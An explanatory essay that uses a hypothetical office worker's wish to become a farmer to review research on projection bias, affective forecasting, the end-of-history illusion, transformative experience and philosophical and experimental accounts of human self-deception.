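Fewer of the hungry workers chose a Mars bar for after lunch, which shows they knew they would want one less then. But 42% still chose one, compared with 26% of those who chose after lunch for after lunch. Their choices were about 30% of the way from the correct answer to their present appetite. For workers who had just eaten and were choosing for a hungry afternoon, the figure was about 40%. These are very rough estimates of α, because they are based on shares of people and not on how much anyone wanted a snack. Loewenstein and colleagues also warn that α probably differs between kinds of want, so nobody knows what it would be for wanting a farm.

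*Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007), a field study of orders for cold-weather items, found the same kind of mistake among people spending their own money. Buyers were 3.95% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. The cold seems to have led some people to overestimate how much they wanted a coat. The effect is small, but returns are a crude measure of regret because many people keep coats they don't want.

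Projection bias does more harm when a person can say yes on any day but can't easily take it back. Loewenstein and colleagues show this with a buyer whose liking for something varies at random from day to day. If m is what it seems worth today, m̄ is its average worth and P is its cost per day of use, the buyer goes ahead on the first day when

m̄ + α(m − m̄) ≥ P

Suppose the farm is worth 3 to Daniel on an average day and costs 4, so he shouldn't buy it. With an α of 0.4, he will buy it on any day when it feels worth 5.5 or more. If that happens on only one day in fifty, the chance of at least one such day in eight months is still over 99%. He can reconsider every day he decides against the farm, but he only has to decide in favour once. So even a mild wish that comes and goes could eventually have led Daniel to ask for a resignation letter. A strong and steady wish could have done the same,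 so his friend can learn rather little from the request alone.

### Predicting feelings

Daniel expects the farm to make him happier. Psychologists call this kind of prediction an affective forecast. As Wilson and Gilbert found, people often overestimate how strong a feeling will be and how long it will last, but they often predict correctly whether it will be good or bad.

Loewenstein and colleagues describe a study in which Jepson, Loewenstein and Ubel asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later, with and without a transplant. Those who got a kidney later reported a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't reported a higher one. Assistant professors also expected getting or being refused tenure to affect them more than former assistant professors said it had. If Daniel is like these people, he is probably right that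 he would be glad to wake up on the farm, but overestimates how glad he would be by the second spring.

One explanation is that people underestimate how well they will adapt. Another is that they forget how much else will be going on in their lives. Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried to correct both errors in healthy people, who usually rate life with a serious illness lower than patients do. Participants who thought carefully about how patients adapt gave ratings closer to the patients' own. Those who thought about the rest of a patient's life gave even lower ratings than before, which made their forecasts worse.

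This was a study of illness, and the two exercises might work differently for a change that someone longs for. But it suggests that Daniel's friend, besides reminding him that he will still have to go to the dentist, could ask him what it will be like to feed the goats for the four-hundredth time.

People sometimes mispredict even the direction in which their feelings will change. Loewenstein and colleagues mention noise as a possible exception to their theory, because people seem to expect to get used to it but tend to become more irritated instead. Daniel should therefore find out whether the neighbours have noisy dogs.

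### The end-of-history illusion

Projection bias could make people think that they have more or less finished changing. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, tested this idea on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, most of them recruited through a television show's website. To study preferences, they asked 7,130 people to name their favourite music, food, hobby and kind of holiday, and their best friend. "Reporters" then said whether each answer would have been the same ten years earlier, while "predictors" said whether it would be the same in ten years' time.

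The researchers then compared predictions and reports that covered the same decade of life, matching 18-year-olds with 28-year-olds, 19-year-olds with 29-year-olds, and so on. People predicted fewer changes than those ten years older remembered. Studies of personality and of values had the same result. The gap narrowed with age for values and preferences, but people over 50 still showed it.

In a smaller study of 170 people, some said what they would pay now to see their current favourite band perform in ten years. Others said what they would pay to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform within the next week. The first group offered 61% more. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, doubts that the comparison is fair, because people know things about an old favourite that they can't yet know about a current one. They may have already seen the old band four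 times, or disliked its later albums.

Jarrett's main objection to the whole project is that Quoidbach and colleagues compared predictions with memories, and never followed anyone for ten years to see how much they changed. The predictors may have been right, and the reporters may have exaggerated how much they had changed. To check, the researchers looked at a separate survey that had measured the personalities of 3,808 American adults twice, about ten years apart. They calculated how closely each pair of personality scores agreed, with a higher figure meaning less change. Agreement was 0.52 for the people in the survey, 0.51 for the reporters and 0.65 for the predictors. This suggests that the reporters remembered about the right amount of change and the predictors expected too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire, so the comparison is rough.

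Jarrett also points out that someone might expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Daniel could become either more or less sociable, "the same as now" is his best single guess, and giving it would not mean he expects to stay the same. This is a good objection to the personality study, but a weaker one to the study of preferences, where people only had to say "same" or "different". And when Quoidbach and colleagues asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change as a person, reported change still exceeded predicted change.

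Some people may also know roughly how personalities develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open to experience over the past ten years but did not expect to become any more open. Earlier research found that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off, so what looks like an illusion could be at least partly an accurate belief.

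Later studies measured change directly. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of the same American survey, about nine years apart, in which 2,390 people had rated their lives from 0 to 10 and predicted their future ratings. Of these people, 37.7% were accurate, 26.4% expected too much change and 35.9% expected too little. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people were either accurate or expected too much change, which is true, but among those who were wrong, expecting too little was more common.

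The original researchers replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) that Harris and Busseri had relied mainly on averages, which can stay level while individuals' satisfaction rises and falls. When they analysed the survey person by person, they found that people had changed more than they themselves had predicted. The gap was small, apparently about 0.15 of a point.

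Even this small gap may be partly an artefact. Suppose Daniel's satisfaction with life is a steady 7, but his answers vary with his mood. He says 7 today, predicts 7, and in ten years happens to say 8. The analysis would count him as having underestimated his own change, though his satisfaction hasn't changed. His prediction doesn't vary separately from today's rating, because he gives both at the same sitting.

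The same problem affects *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017), which followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. On average, both groups changed more than they had predicted and more than they later remembered, which counts against the idea that memory exaggerates change. But the more reliable of the two personality questionnaires was the only measure that didn't fit this pattern, as we would expect if inconsistent answers had produced some of the effect.

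More usefully, Molouki and colleagues found that students whose personality scores fell over the year, by an average of 12 points on a 100-point scale, had predicted a rise of nearly 4. Those whose scores rose by 13 had predicted a rise of nearly 8. People seem to find it easier to imagine becoming kinder and more organized than becoming lazier. Daniel probably pictures himself getting better at milking and hasn't considered that he might become lazier and put off mending the fence.

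Children make a similar mistake. In *Forever young* (2024), 256 children aged 4 to 11 accepted that they used to be different but didn't expect to change further. The pattern disappeared when another 83 children answered about other people. So the children could imagine someone else's tastes changing but had difficulty imagining changes in their own.

The evidence that people underestimate how much they will change is fairly good, but nobody has a trustworthy figure for the size of the underestimate. The evidence is also little help in predicting whether a particular want will last, since most people's favourite food could change while their wish to live near the sea stayed the same.

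### Experiences that change the person judging them

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some choices, Daniel can't predict his future tastes even in principle. So far we have assumed that he can but does it badly. An experience is *epistemically* transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it. It is *personally* transformative if it changes what the person most cares about. Paul's main example, having a first child, is both. Other candidates include going to war, moving to a new country and changing career, so Daniel's choice may qualify.

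The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally on the basis of what a life would be like, a person has to judge how good it would be to live it.
2. People ordinarily make this judgment by imagining themselves in that life.
3. Nobody can accurately imagine a transformative experience before having it.
4. So nobody can choose such an experience rationally on this basis.

The person's priorities may also change. A woman who prefers travelling to settling down might prefer settling down once she has a baby. It is unclear which preference should guide her now. Some philosophers say only her present preferences count. Richard Pettigrew thinks she should also give some weight to her past and possible future ones.

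Katherine is in a better position to predict whether her wish for a child will last than she was before her first, because she now knows what parenthood is like, including being woken at four by someone she loves. A second child would still bring surprises.

The most obvious reply to Paul is that people can learn how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa make this point. Someone who has never been seasick can learn from other people that it is horrible. Pettigrew shows how to use such testimony in a decision. Suppose that among former office workers who resemble Daniel and took up farming, 70% value the life at 2 and 30% value it at 6. Daniel doesn't know which group he would join, but he can calculate

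(0.7 × 2) + (0.3 × 6) = 3.2

This is less than the 4 he would lose by moving. He had imagined 4.4, so by using the statistics he would avoid a mistake.

Paul has two answers. The first is that statistics about large groups aren't detailed enough to predict how a particular person will find the experience. That is true, and it gives Daniel a reason to be uncertain, but not to ignore the figures. The second is that a person who chooses a life from a table, without being able to imagine living it, isn't choosing authentically. Some readers will share this worry, but Daniel could use the figures to check a choice he makes for his own reasons, which doesn't seem inauthentic.

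It also matters how large a part the unknown experience plays. Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli propose that people weigh several criteria and leave blank the ones they can't judge. Say that Daniel gives 40% of the weight to paying off his debts, which he can do only in the city. He gives 35% to seeing his mother, who lives halfway between the two, and 25% to what the life would feel like. The city already scores

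0.40 + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.575

The farm can't score more than 0.425, even if farming turns out to be bliss, so he can decide without knowing what farming is like. Reuter and Messerli found that people often do give experience less than half the weight in a decision, even when choosing whether to have a child. Paul and two colleagues reply that people may give experience so little weight only because they find it hard to evaluate.

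Some evidence also counts against Paul's third premise. Messerli and Angela Mathony compared predictions of happiness for transformative and ordinary experiences, and found that people made errors about equally often in both. This suggests that the usual errors of forecasting may be a bigger problem for Daniel than any barrier specific to transformative experiences. It doesn't show that he can imagine farming, since a person could predict their general happiness fairly well and still have no idea what lambing is like.

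Statistics help less with the problem of changing priorities. People who move to farms may come to love them partly because they stop caring about the friends they left behind. Their reports of happiness would be sincere and accurate, but Daniel still cares about his friends and might reasonably not want to stop.

### Testing a want before acting on it

The simplest test is to wait. American cooling-off laws let people cancel certain purchases within a few days, and many states make people wait after filing for marriage or divorce before their status changes. Loewenstein and colleagues argue that such rules protect people from projection bias and give salespeople less reason to stir up enthusiasm that will fade within days. This is a prediction from their model, and they don't measure whether people given a cooling-off period have fewer regrets.

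Waiting can rule out a mood that passes before the wait ends. A few days may not be enough, even when the matter is grave. In a study of 168 cancer patients in hospital for end-of-life care, the patients' will to live varied by an average of 30% over 12 hours and by more than 60% over 30 days. Daniel has waited eight months, far longer than any cooling-off law requires, so his want is unlikely to be the product of just one bad week. But if his job or the videos are sustaining it, he won't find that out by spending another eight months with both.

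He could learn more by changing his circumstances and asking himself again. He might take a month off from the videos, or consider the question during a good week at work or while visiting friends who have no interest in goats. If the want disappears whenever he has slept well, it may depend on his being tired, which waiting alone might not have revealed.

It would be a mistake, though, to assume that his answer in the good week is the true one, because projection bias works in both directions. Suppose that the farm, worth 8 to him on a bad Sunday, is worth only 1 on a cheerful Wednesday. With the same α and the same true future value of 2, his Wednesday prediction is

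(0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = 1.6

which is slightly too low, while his Sunday prediction of 4.4 is much too high. In this model, the truth lies between the two predictions whenever the future value lies between the two present ones. So Daniel can get a range by asking himself in very different moods, even though he doesn't know his own α. If moving would be worth it at both ends of the range, his mood probably isn't misleading him. Here it would be worth it only at the top.

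Trying farming on a small scale would test whether Daniel likes the work as well as the idea of it. Two weeks of mucking out in February could show him that he can't stand it, but not that he would still enjoy it after two years, because at first everything would be new. A disappointing fortnight isn't conclusive either, because some tastes grow with practice. Loewenstein and colleagues note that projection bias makes people undervalue things they would come to like, and suggest that this may be one reason why firms offer free trials.

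A trial can also create an attachment. In an experiment with coffee mugs, people who had been given one wanted an average of $6.37 to part with it, while people without one would pay only $1.85. Each group underestimated how differently the other felt. In another study, people named a lower selling price when they imagined owning a mug than they did once they had it. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people may buy things wrongly believing they can easily give them back. Daniel would do better to look after somebody else's goats than to buy two as a trial, because if he still has them next year, it may be because he can't bear to sell them.

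People who have already lived the life Daniel wants can correct mistakes that he couldn't detect by examining himself. Healthy people in one study predicted that life on long-term dialysis would rate 0.39, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Patients on dialysis rated it 0.56. Someone facing dialysis would learn more from the patients than from imagining it. Daniel, likewise, should talk to people who have farmed for several years, including some who gave up, and ask what an ordinary day is like. They can tell him whether people in general tire of farming, but he still has to judge how much he resembles them.

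He could also ask what would happen to somebody else in his position. The children in *Forever young* did better with questions about other people, and adults may benefit from the same change of perspective, though that study didn't test them. It also helps to think about past wants first. Three-year-olds tend to insist that they will keep wanting what they want now. *Anchored in the present*, which reports four experiments with 233 children, found that they predicted their future preferences accurately when prompted to consider their past ones. Daniel's friend could ask what he longed for at 20 and at 25, and how long each longing lasted. If most were gone within a year, the longing for the farm would have to be an exception to last longer.

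Some of these tests can be combined. If Daniel can get unpaid leave, he could rent a room on a working farm from November to March, keep his flat, and stay away from the videos. If he decided in March not to buy a smallholding, he would have lost a winter's pay, which is much less than he would lose by buying one and selling it again. But the winter would help him only if he could admit to himself that he had hated it.

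## What it is to deceive oneself

Suppose Daniel does rent a room on a farm for the winter, and hates it. He gets up late, quarrels with the farmer and counts the days until March. Back home, he tells his friend that it was a hard season with a difficult boss, and that he is now certain he wants a farm of his own. He isn't trying to fool his friend. If he has fooled anyone, it is himself, and philosophers have found it surprisingly hard to explain how he could have.

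When one person deceives another, the deceiver usually knows the truth and sets out to make the victim believe something else. If self-deception works in the same way, Daniel has to play both parts. Mele (1998), in *Real Self-Deception*, describes two puzzles that follow. The static puzzle concerns Daniel's state of mind:

1. As the deceiver, he believes that he doesn't want to farm.
2. As the victim, he believes that he does.
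3. So he holds two contradictory beliefs at once.
4. Nobody can do that, at least not in full awareness.

The dynamic puzzle concerns how he got into this state:

1. People deceive intentionally, and so they know that they are doing it.
2. Daniel therefore knows he is trying to make himself believe something false.
3. A trick doesn't work on someone who knows about it.
4. So his attempt must fail.

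The static puzzle arises only if Daniel believes he wants the farm and also believes he doesn't. Mixed feelings, such as wanting both the farm and the city, don't create it.

A few philosophers conclude that self-deception is impossible, but most reject one of the steps in the argument. Mele points out that a patient person can deceive himself and avoid both puzzles. Ike, a forgetful prankster, falsely writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class today, expecting to forget that he made it up. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Ike never holds both beliefs at once, and by the time the trick works, he has forgotten it. But people very rarely acquire false beliefs this way, and the example doesn't fit Daniel, who kept no diary.

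### Keeping two beliefs apart

Donald Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, he distinguished believing two contradictory things from believing a contradiction. Daniel might believe that he wants to farm and also believe that he doesn't, without ever combining the two into the thought "I do and I don't". This is possible if something in his mind keeps the beliefs apart. Davidson compared such a mind to "a brain suffering from a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy", though he denied that the mind's parts were separate agents.

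In this account, people form the welcome belief because they already hold the unwelcome one. Part of Daniel has recognized that he doesn't want to farm, which gives him a reason to persuade himself that he does. That would explain why he changes the subject whenever his friend mentions the allotment he abandoned.

Mele thinks this demands too much of self-deceivers. Evidence can feel threatening before a person has worked out what it shows, so Daniel could wince at the memory of the milking shed without concluding anything about what he wants. Another worry is that Davidson supposed a division in the mind just to solve the puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a consensus, even among philosophers who think self-deception is intentional, that a theory should avoid mental divisions that nothing else requires.

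The account has a further difficulty when the false belief is about a desire, because it assumes that part of Daniel knows what he wants. Katherine spent months wondering whether she wanted another child, and she may have had no settled answer to find. If Daniel's wants are equally unsettled, no part of him can know what he wants and hide it from the rest.

### Motives without a plan

Mele's own answer gives up both the contradictory beliefs and the plan. He thinks the following conditions are enough for a person to enter self-deception in coming to believe something:

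1. The belief is false.
2. A motive biases the way the person treats the evidence.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief in a normal way, and not through some freak chain of events.
4. The evidence the person has supports the opposite belief better.

In most of Mele's examples, people want something outside their own minds to be true, such as that a husband is faithful. Daniel's case is odder, because he wants it to be true that he *wants* something. This is less strange than it sounds. He has told everyone about the farm, and if he was always meant for the land, then losing the promotion hardly matters. A motive like this could bias him in each of the four ways that Mele lists:

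- He misreads evidence against his belief, by taking his misery that winter as a fact about the farmer and not about farming.
- He misreads other evidence as support. He was so bored that he spent whole days planning his own farm, and he sees the planning as proof of his passion.
- He dwells on one bright morning in March and rarely thinks about January.
- He telephones two smallholders who love the life, and never gets round to calling the one who gave up.

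He may do some of these things on purpose, but that doesn't mean he does them to deceive himself. Mele describes Beth, a 12-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of the two of them playing because they comfort her, and turns away from memories of being left behind when he went to play ball with her brothers. She intended only to feel better, but she comes to believe, wrongly, that he cared for her more than for anyone else.

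José Luis Bermúdez objects that many strong desires don't distort people's beliefs, and that Mele needs to explain why others do. Mele answers that it depends on which mistake would be worse for the person. Parents whose son is accused of treason would suffer terribly if they wrongly thought him guilty. The agents who work for him would be in danger if they wrongly thought him innocent, so they need less evidence to suspect him than his parents do. This also helps explain why people sometimes deceive themselves into believing something they *don't* want to be true. Katherine, terrified of being a bad mother, might treat one weary evening as proof that she never wanted children, because missing a warning sign seems to her the worse mistake.

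Daniel lost nothing by wrongly believing, on his sofa, that he wanted a farm. A mortgage would make the same mistake very expensive, so on Mele's account he should become more careful as the purchase gets closer, as some people surely do. Bermúdez replies that even when wrongly rejecting a belief would be worse for people than wrongly accepting it, they don't always deceive themselves. Mele accepts that his account won't predict every case.

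Other critics think Mele makes self-deceivers too comfortable. Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she won't look at her test results, and she feels dread when her teacher emails her. If she simply believed she was doing well, she would have nothing to dread. Mele replies that a person can believe something and still suspect that it is false. That seems enough to explain Ellen's case, since plenty of people leave a letter from the bank unopened without knowing what it says.

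### Something less than belief

Suspicion is a less convincing explanation when someone consistently acts as if the unwelcome view were true. In Amélie Rorty's example, Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist, denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes unusually warm letters to her relatives, as though she were about to go away. Some philosophers conclude that she doesn't really believe she is well. Tamar Gendler thinks that people like Androvna are pretending to themselves. Eric Funkhouser thinks they falsely believe that they hold the welcome view.

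One version of Daniel is like this too. He says he wants to farm and has bought the boots, but he has also signed a two-year lease on his flat and put his name down for next season's football. Gendler could say that he is playing the part of a future farmer, mainly for himself, and that he stops whenever he would have to give something up. On this view he has only one real belief about what he wants, with no other belief to contradict it.

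Kevin Lynch objects that a person who knows the truth and merely avoids thinking about it has not deceived himself. This seems right if Daniel would admit after three beers that he is never going to move, but it is less clear if he would be astonished to hear it. Other philosophers suggest that a self-deceiver's confidence goes up and down, which would describe Daniel if he were sure about the farm on Sunday night and doubtful by Wednesday.

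### Bad faith

In Jean-Paul Sartre's best-known example of what he called bad faith, a woman avoids the question of what she wants. She is out with a man who she knows is attracted to her. She hasn't decided how she feels, and is enjoying the uncertainty. Then he takes her hand. Leaving it there would be flirting, and pulling it away would spoil the evening. She leaves it there without noticing that she has, and talks about life in the loftiest terms while her hand lies in his like an object that has nothing to do with her.

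She is right about the man, but in Sartre's view she is denying that she is free to choose and responsible for choosing. Daniel could do the same by saying that farming is in his blood. He would then be treating his desire to farm as a fixed fact about himself, like his height, which leaves him nothing to decide. His eight months of watching videos also look a little like the woman leaving her hand in the man's. He neither resigned nor gave up the idea, and as long as he kept watching, he didn't have to do either.

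Sartre's account has trouble with the dynamic puzzle. The woman has to avoid noticing one particular thing, which seems hard to do without some idea of what it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for Herbert Fingarette, whom Sartre influenced. Fingarette thought that self-deceivers follow a policy of not spelling something out to themselves, but they would also have to avoid noticing the policy.

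The woman also may not believe anything false. She doesn't yet know what she wants, and people are entitled to take longer than one evening to find out. Bad faith may describe well how people put off deciding about their desires, but they can do this without deceiving themselves about what those desires are.

### When the feeling is real

In van Fraassen (1985), *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire*, the narrator of an invented story hears from a former lover, Mme. X, after many years. He writes that he has never forgotten her, and they agree to meet. A week before the meeting he falls wildly in love with a woman on the Metro. He thinks about her constantly, and nothing gives him more joy than seeing her happy. The feeling fades within months, but by then it has made a reunion impossible.

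His love for the woman on the Metro was as real as such feelings get, but he may not have seen that falling in love got him out of a meeting he didn't want. Daniel could be deceiving himself in the same way. He might be truly drawn to the farm, and if a friend asked "Do you really want this?", he would answer truthfully. His self-deception would be about why he came to want it when he did, and what wanting it saves him from thinking about. This is close to Colburn's idea of a preference whose true explanation has to stay hidden, and it is probably the kind of self-deception that questions about the want itself are least likely to uncover.

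But van Fraassen also gives another version of the story, in which perhaps the narrator badly wanted the reunion, feared being rejected again, and clutched at the first safe thing he met. The same events fit both versions. A reader who accuses him of self-deception has to choose one, and may have motives for the choice.

### Lies, wishes, ignorance and changes of mind

*The irrational project* (Griffioen, 2010) discusses the example of Parker, a neurologist and expert on Parkinson's disease. His hands shake, he stumbles and shuffles, and the disease runs in his family, but he attributes his symptoms to stress. He might have failed to connect the signs, in which case a colleague could easily correct him. He might have a disorder that makes him unable to recognize his own illness. An ordinary quirk of reasoning might have misled him, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes to mind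 most vividly. Or he might be unable to face having the disease he has seen cripple his patients. Only the last explanation looks like self-deception, and some philosophers would also require some action on his part, such as avoiding the subject with his colleagues.

Daniel can come home in March and say "I want a farm" for just as many reasons.

| Daniel | What has happened | Why it differs from self-deception |
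|---|---|---|
| The liar | He knows he is finished with farming, but has told everyone he is leaving and can't bear to back down. | He has no false belief. He means to give his friend one. |
| The wishful thinker | Flu sent him home after one mild week. He assumes he would have loved the rest. | He believes what he would like to believe, but has little evidence against it. |
| The ignorant | He enjoyed the winter, and hasn't realized that what he enjoyed was living with the two other lodgers. | No motive led him astray. He would probably accept the correction. |
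| The one who changed his mind | He hated January and said so. In February he learned to milk, and he began to look forward to the mornings. | New evidence changed his view, and he can freely admit the old one. |

The line between self-deception and wishful thinking is the vaguest of these. If Daniel had stayed for three mild weeks and one wet one, his case could count as either, depending on whether a self-deceiver has to recognize the evidence against his belief or, as Mele thinks, only has to have it.

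### Why honesty asks for more

A person can fail to be honest with themselves without deceiving themselves. Richard Holton describes people who readily admit that they ignore certain facts because those facts would undermine a belief they cherish. Daniel might say, "I'm not calling the woman who gave up, because she'd only put me off." Holton would call him wilfully ignorant but not self-deceived, since he has no false view of what he is doing. But he is hardly being honest with himself, since he refuses to hear unwelcome evidence.

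Luck can also keep a person from being self-deceived. On Mele's account, nobody is self-deceived in believing something true. So if Daniel really does want to farm, he isn't self-deceived in thinking so, even if he avoided every inconvenient fact and reached the right answer by a method that could just as easily have given him the wrong one. And someone who never asks what they want may have no false beliefs about it because they have no beliefs about it at all.

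A confession of self-deception can itself be self-deceptive. Van Fraassen discusses a poem by George Crabbe about an old sailor who left a wife and children in Spain, came home to his first love, and now dreams only of Spain. The sailor could spare himself much pain by deciding that his Spanish happiness had been an illusion. Similarly, if no bank will lend to Daniel, he might say that he was only ever fooling himself about the goats. This would sound frank, but it could be another case of the fox and the grapes. An honest Daniel would look for evidence against the confession, as he would against a boast.

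Van Fraassen is more pessimistic. He thinks that once people take self-deception seriously, it casts doubt on every story they tell about themselves, including the story that they deceived themselves. This gives Daniel good reason to hold his conclusions tentatively, but he needn't treat them all as equally doubtful, because he can check some of them, for instance by asking the farmer how often he got up late.

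### Cheating on a test of one's own heart

Researchers who want to observe self-deception need evidence that a person sincerely holds a false belief, that a motive produced the belief, and that the person had good evidence against it.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in circulating cold water for as long as they could bear. The students were then told that people have one of two types of heart, one of which goes with a longer and healthier life. Some heard that people with the good type tolerate cold water for longer after exercise, and others heard the reverse. After a minute on an exercise bicycle, they put an arm back in the water.

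Most students' tolerance changed in the direction that meant good news about their hearts. Keeping an arm in cold water can't improve anyone's heart, so they were in effect cheating on their own diagnosis. According to Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), 29 of the 38 said they hadn't tried to change their result, and about 60% of those 29 concluded they had the healthy type of heart. The few who admitted trying were more pessimistic about their hearts, so they seem to have attempted self-deception and failed.

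Quattrone and Tversky thought that many of the deniers believed they hadn't tried and unconsciously believed that they had. Mele sees no need for the second belief. Wanting a healthy heart could have led the students both to hold on longer and to think they weren't trying to. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, reply that to fake a result, something in the student must keep track of both the natural limit and the faked one. That may be true, but people can keep track of something without having a belief about it, as cyclists do when they constantly correct for tilt.

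The study also didn't separate the effects of hoping from those of expecting. Most young people probably expect to have healthy hearts, so the students may also have expected their tolerance to change in the healthy direction. An expectation can alter how pain feels, even without any wish. To rule this out, researchers would need to separate students who hoped for a good result from those who merely expected one. The original study had only 38 students, too few to divide much further.

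Mijović-Prelec and Prelec explain the students' behaviour with a model in which people choose actions partly for what the actions tell them about themselves:

total value = value of the act itself + λ × value of the news it brings

where λ is the weight a person gives to the news. Take a student who thinks there is a 50% chance that her heart is healthy. Let staying in the water for another ten seconds cost her 3 in discomfort, let a healthy heart be worth 20 to her, and let λ be 1. If she takes her own behaviour at face value, holding on might raise the chance to 70% and giving up might lower it to 30%. She compares

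−3 + (20 × 0.7) = 11 with 20 × 0.3 = 6

and holds on. Now suppose she realizes that people hold on because they want good news. Holding on then proves little, and raises the chance only to 55%. Giving up is still bad news, so she compares

−3 + (20 × 0.55) = 8 with 6

and holds on anyway, though it hardly reassures her. In the same way, Daniel might say every Sunday that he is going to farm, long after saying it has stopped convincing him, because a Sunday on which he didn't say it would tell him something he doesn't want to know. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think this could explain why self-deceivers are so touchy. They describe a doctoral student with nothing to show for some six years of work, who announced at a party that she would finish her dissertation within the year. A friend laughed and said that she never would, and she threw her sherry in his face.

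They also tested the idea with 85 Princeton students. The students first sorted 100 Korean characters, which none of them could read, into "male-like" and "female-like" shapes. They sorted the same characters again in a new order, but before seeing each one they guessed which kind it would be. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct classification, and the majority opinion of an earlier group determined what was correct. So if a student guessed "male" and then saw a female-looking character, they could gain only the feeling of having guessed well by calling it male.

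A $40 bonus went to the three students who classified best in one group and to the three who guessed best in the other. Students changed some of their original classifications. If they had done so carelessly, they would have moved towards their guesses about as often as away from them.

| | Bonus for classifying | Bonus for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a classification to match the guess | 18.3% | 23.4% |
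| Changed a classification away from the guess | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Difference | 6.6 points | 14.8 points |

Both groups favoured their guesses, perhaps because people tend to see what they have just predicted. But the difference was more than twice as large among students who badly wanted their guesses to be right. This is probably not because the students with a bonus for classifying were more careful, since the two groups changed their classifications about equally often (30% and 32% of the time). The study is therefore better evidence of a motive than the cold-water experiment, but weaker evidence that anyone was deceived, because a single ambiguous squiggle gives a person so little evidence to ignore.

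### Test-takers who had seen the answers

Zoë Chance, Michael Norton and colleagues (2011), in *Temporal view of the costs and benefits of self-deception*, studied people who had much clearer evidence. Some participants took a test with an answer key at the bottom of the page, and scored higher than people without one. They then wrongly predicted that they would do about as well on a second test that had no key, even when inaccurate predictions cost them money.

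These people knew they had seen the answers, but that alone doesn't make their mistake self-deception. Anyone who reads an answer may honestly think "I knew that" and so lose track of how much the key helped. To count as self-deception, the mistake should grow when people have more reason to want to look clever. One of the four experiments supports this, since participants overpredicted more when they received recognition for their first score. People who only imagined taking the tests didn't expect to be misled by a high score.

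*The Slow Decay and Quick Revival of Self-Deception* (2015), a later paper by the same researchers, found that people's inflated predictions came down only after they had faced their true ability on several tests. When they had another chance to cheat, they overpredicted again. If self-deception about wants works the same way, one bad winter might not be enough to correct Daniel's view of what he wants. But the participants could compare their predictions with their scores, and Daniel has no such score for how much he wanted to farm.

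### Deceiving oneself to persuade others

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Liars give themselves away through shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice, but someone who believes their own falsehood has nothing to hide. Natural selection may therefore have favoured people who deceive themselves first. Trivers later developed this idea into a general theory with William von Hippel.

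Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele tested part of it in two experiments with 688 people, reported in *Deception and self-deception* (2019). Everyone did a difficult mental task. Half then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, in a short face-to-face conversation, that they had done well. When the researchers asked for their private opinion before the conversations, this half overrated their performance more than the others did. The researchers also gave people imprecise feedback, which raised some people's confidence by chance, and those people were then more persuasive. *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* (2014) similarly reports that observers overrate overconfident people.

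People were chosen at random to persuade others, so a general tendency to overrate oneself can't explain the difference between the two halves. Something about the prospect of persuading changed what people believed. Whether this was self-deception depends on the theory. People preparing to persuade others of their ability probably go over their best moments and neglect the rest. Mele could count this as self-deception if it led them to a false belief against the evidence they had. Davidson would also require that they had recognized how badly they did, which the experiments don't show.

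Trivers thought that self-deceivers keep the true belief somewhere out of awareness. Mele points out that this fits badly with the rest of his hypothesis. A hidden belief wouldn't help anyone deceive others, and it might still give them away by making their palms sweat. Trivers would do better to say that self-deceivers don't have the true belief at all.

Wehofsits (2023), in *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, raises a different difficulty. To deceive others, a person must be aware of not believing what they say. The more completely Daniel convinces himself, the less he is deceiving the bank manager, until he is only passing on his own mistake. He may still be partly to blame for that mistake, as a drunk driver is to blame for having drunk. The objection shows that Trivers misdescribed the benefit, but not that there is no benefit. Daniel gets the loan either way,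 and whether this counts as deception would make no difference to natural selection.

The experiments don't show whether the tendency evolved for this purpose, since people might simply learn from experience that confidence persuades. Self-deception also has a drawback that ordinary lying doesn't, because self-deceivers act on the false belief themselves. If Daniel lied to a bank to get a loan for a farm, he could still spend the money on something he actually wanted, but if he believed his own story, he would spend it on the farm.

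## How far one person can judge another's honesty with themselves

Suppose Daniel has returned from his winter on the farm, says he wants one of his own, and believes it. A friend who suspects he is fooling himself can consider what he says, what he does, how long his earlier enthusiasms lasted, and how he reacts when someone mentions an awkward fact. All of this is evidence, but it can have innocent explanations, because people who are honest with themselves also sign leases, abandon allotments and change the subject.

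### Looking for signs of lying

A review of 158 possible signs of lying, drawn from 120 studies, found that nearly three-quarters were unrelated to lying and most of the others were only weakly related. Yet many people would start by watching Daniel's face. According to *I Told You So!*, people in many countries commonly believe that liars look away, fidget and seem nervous, and police officers, teachers and social workers believe this too.

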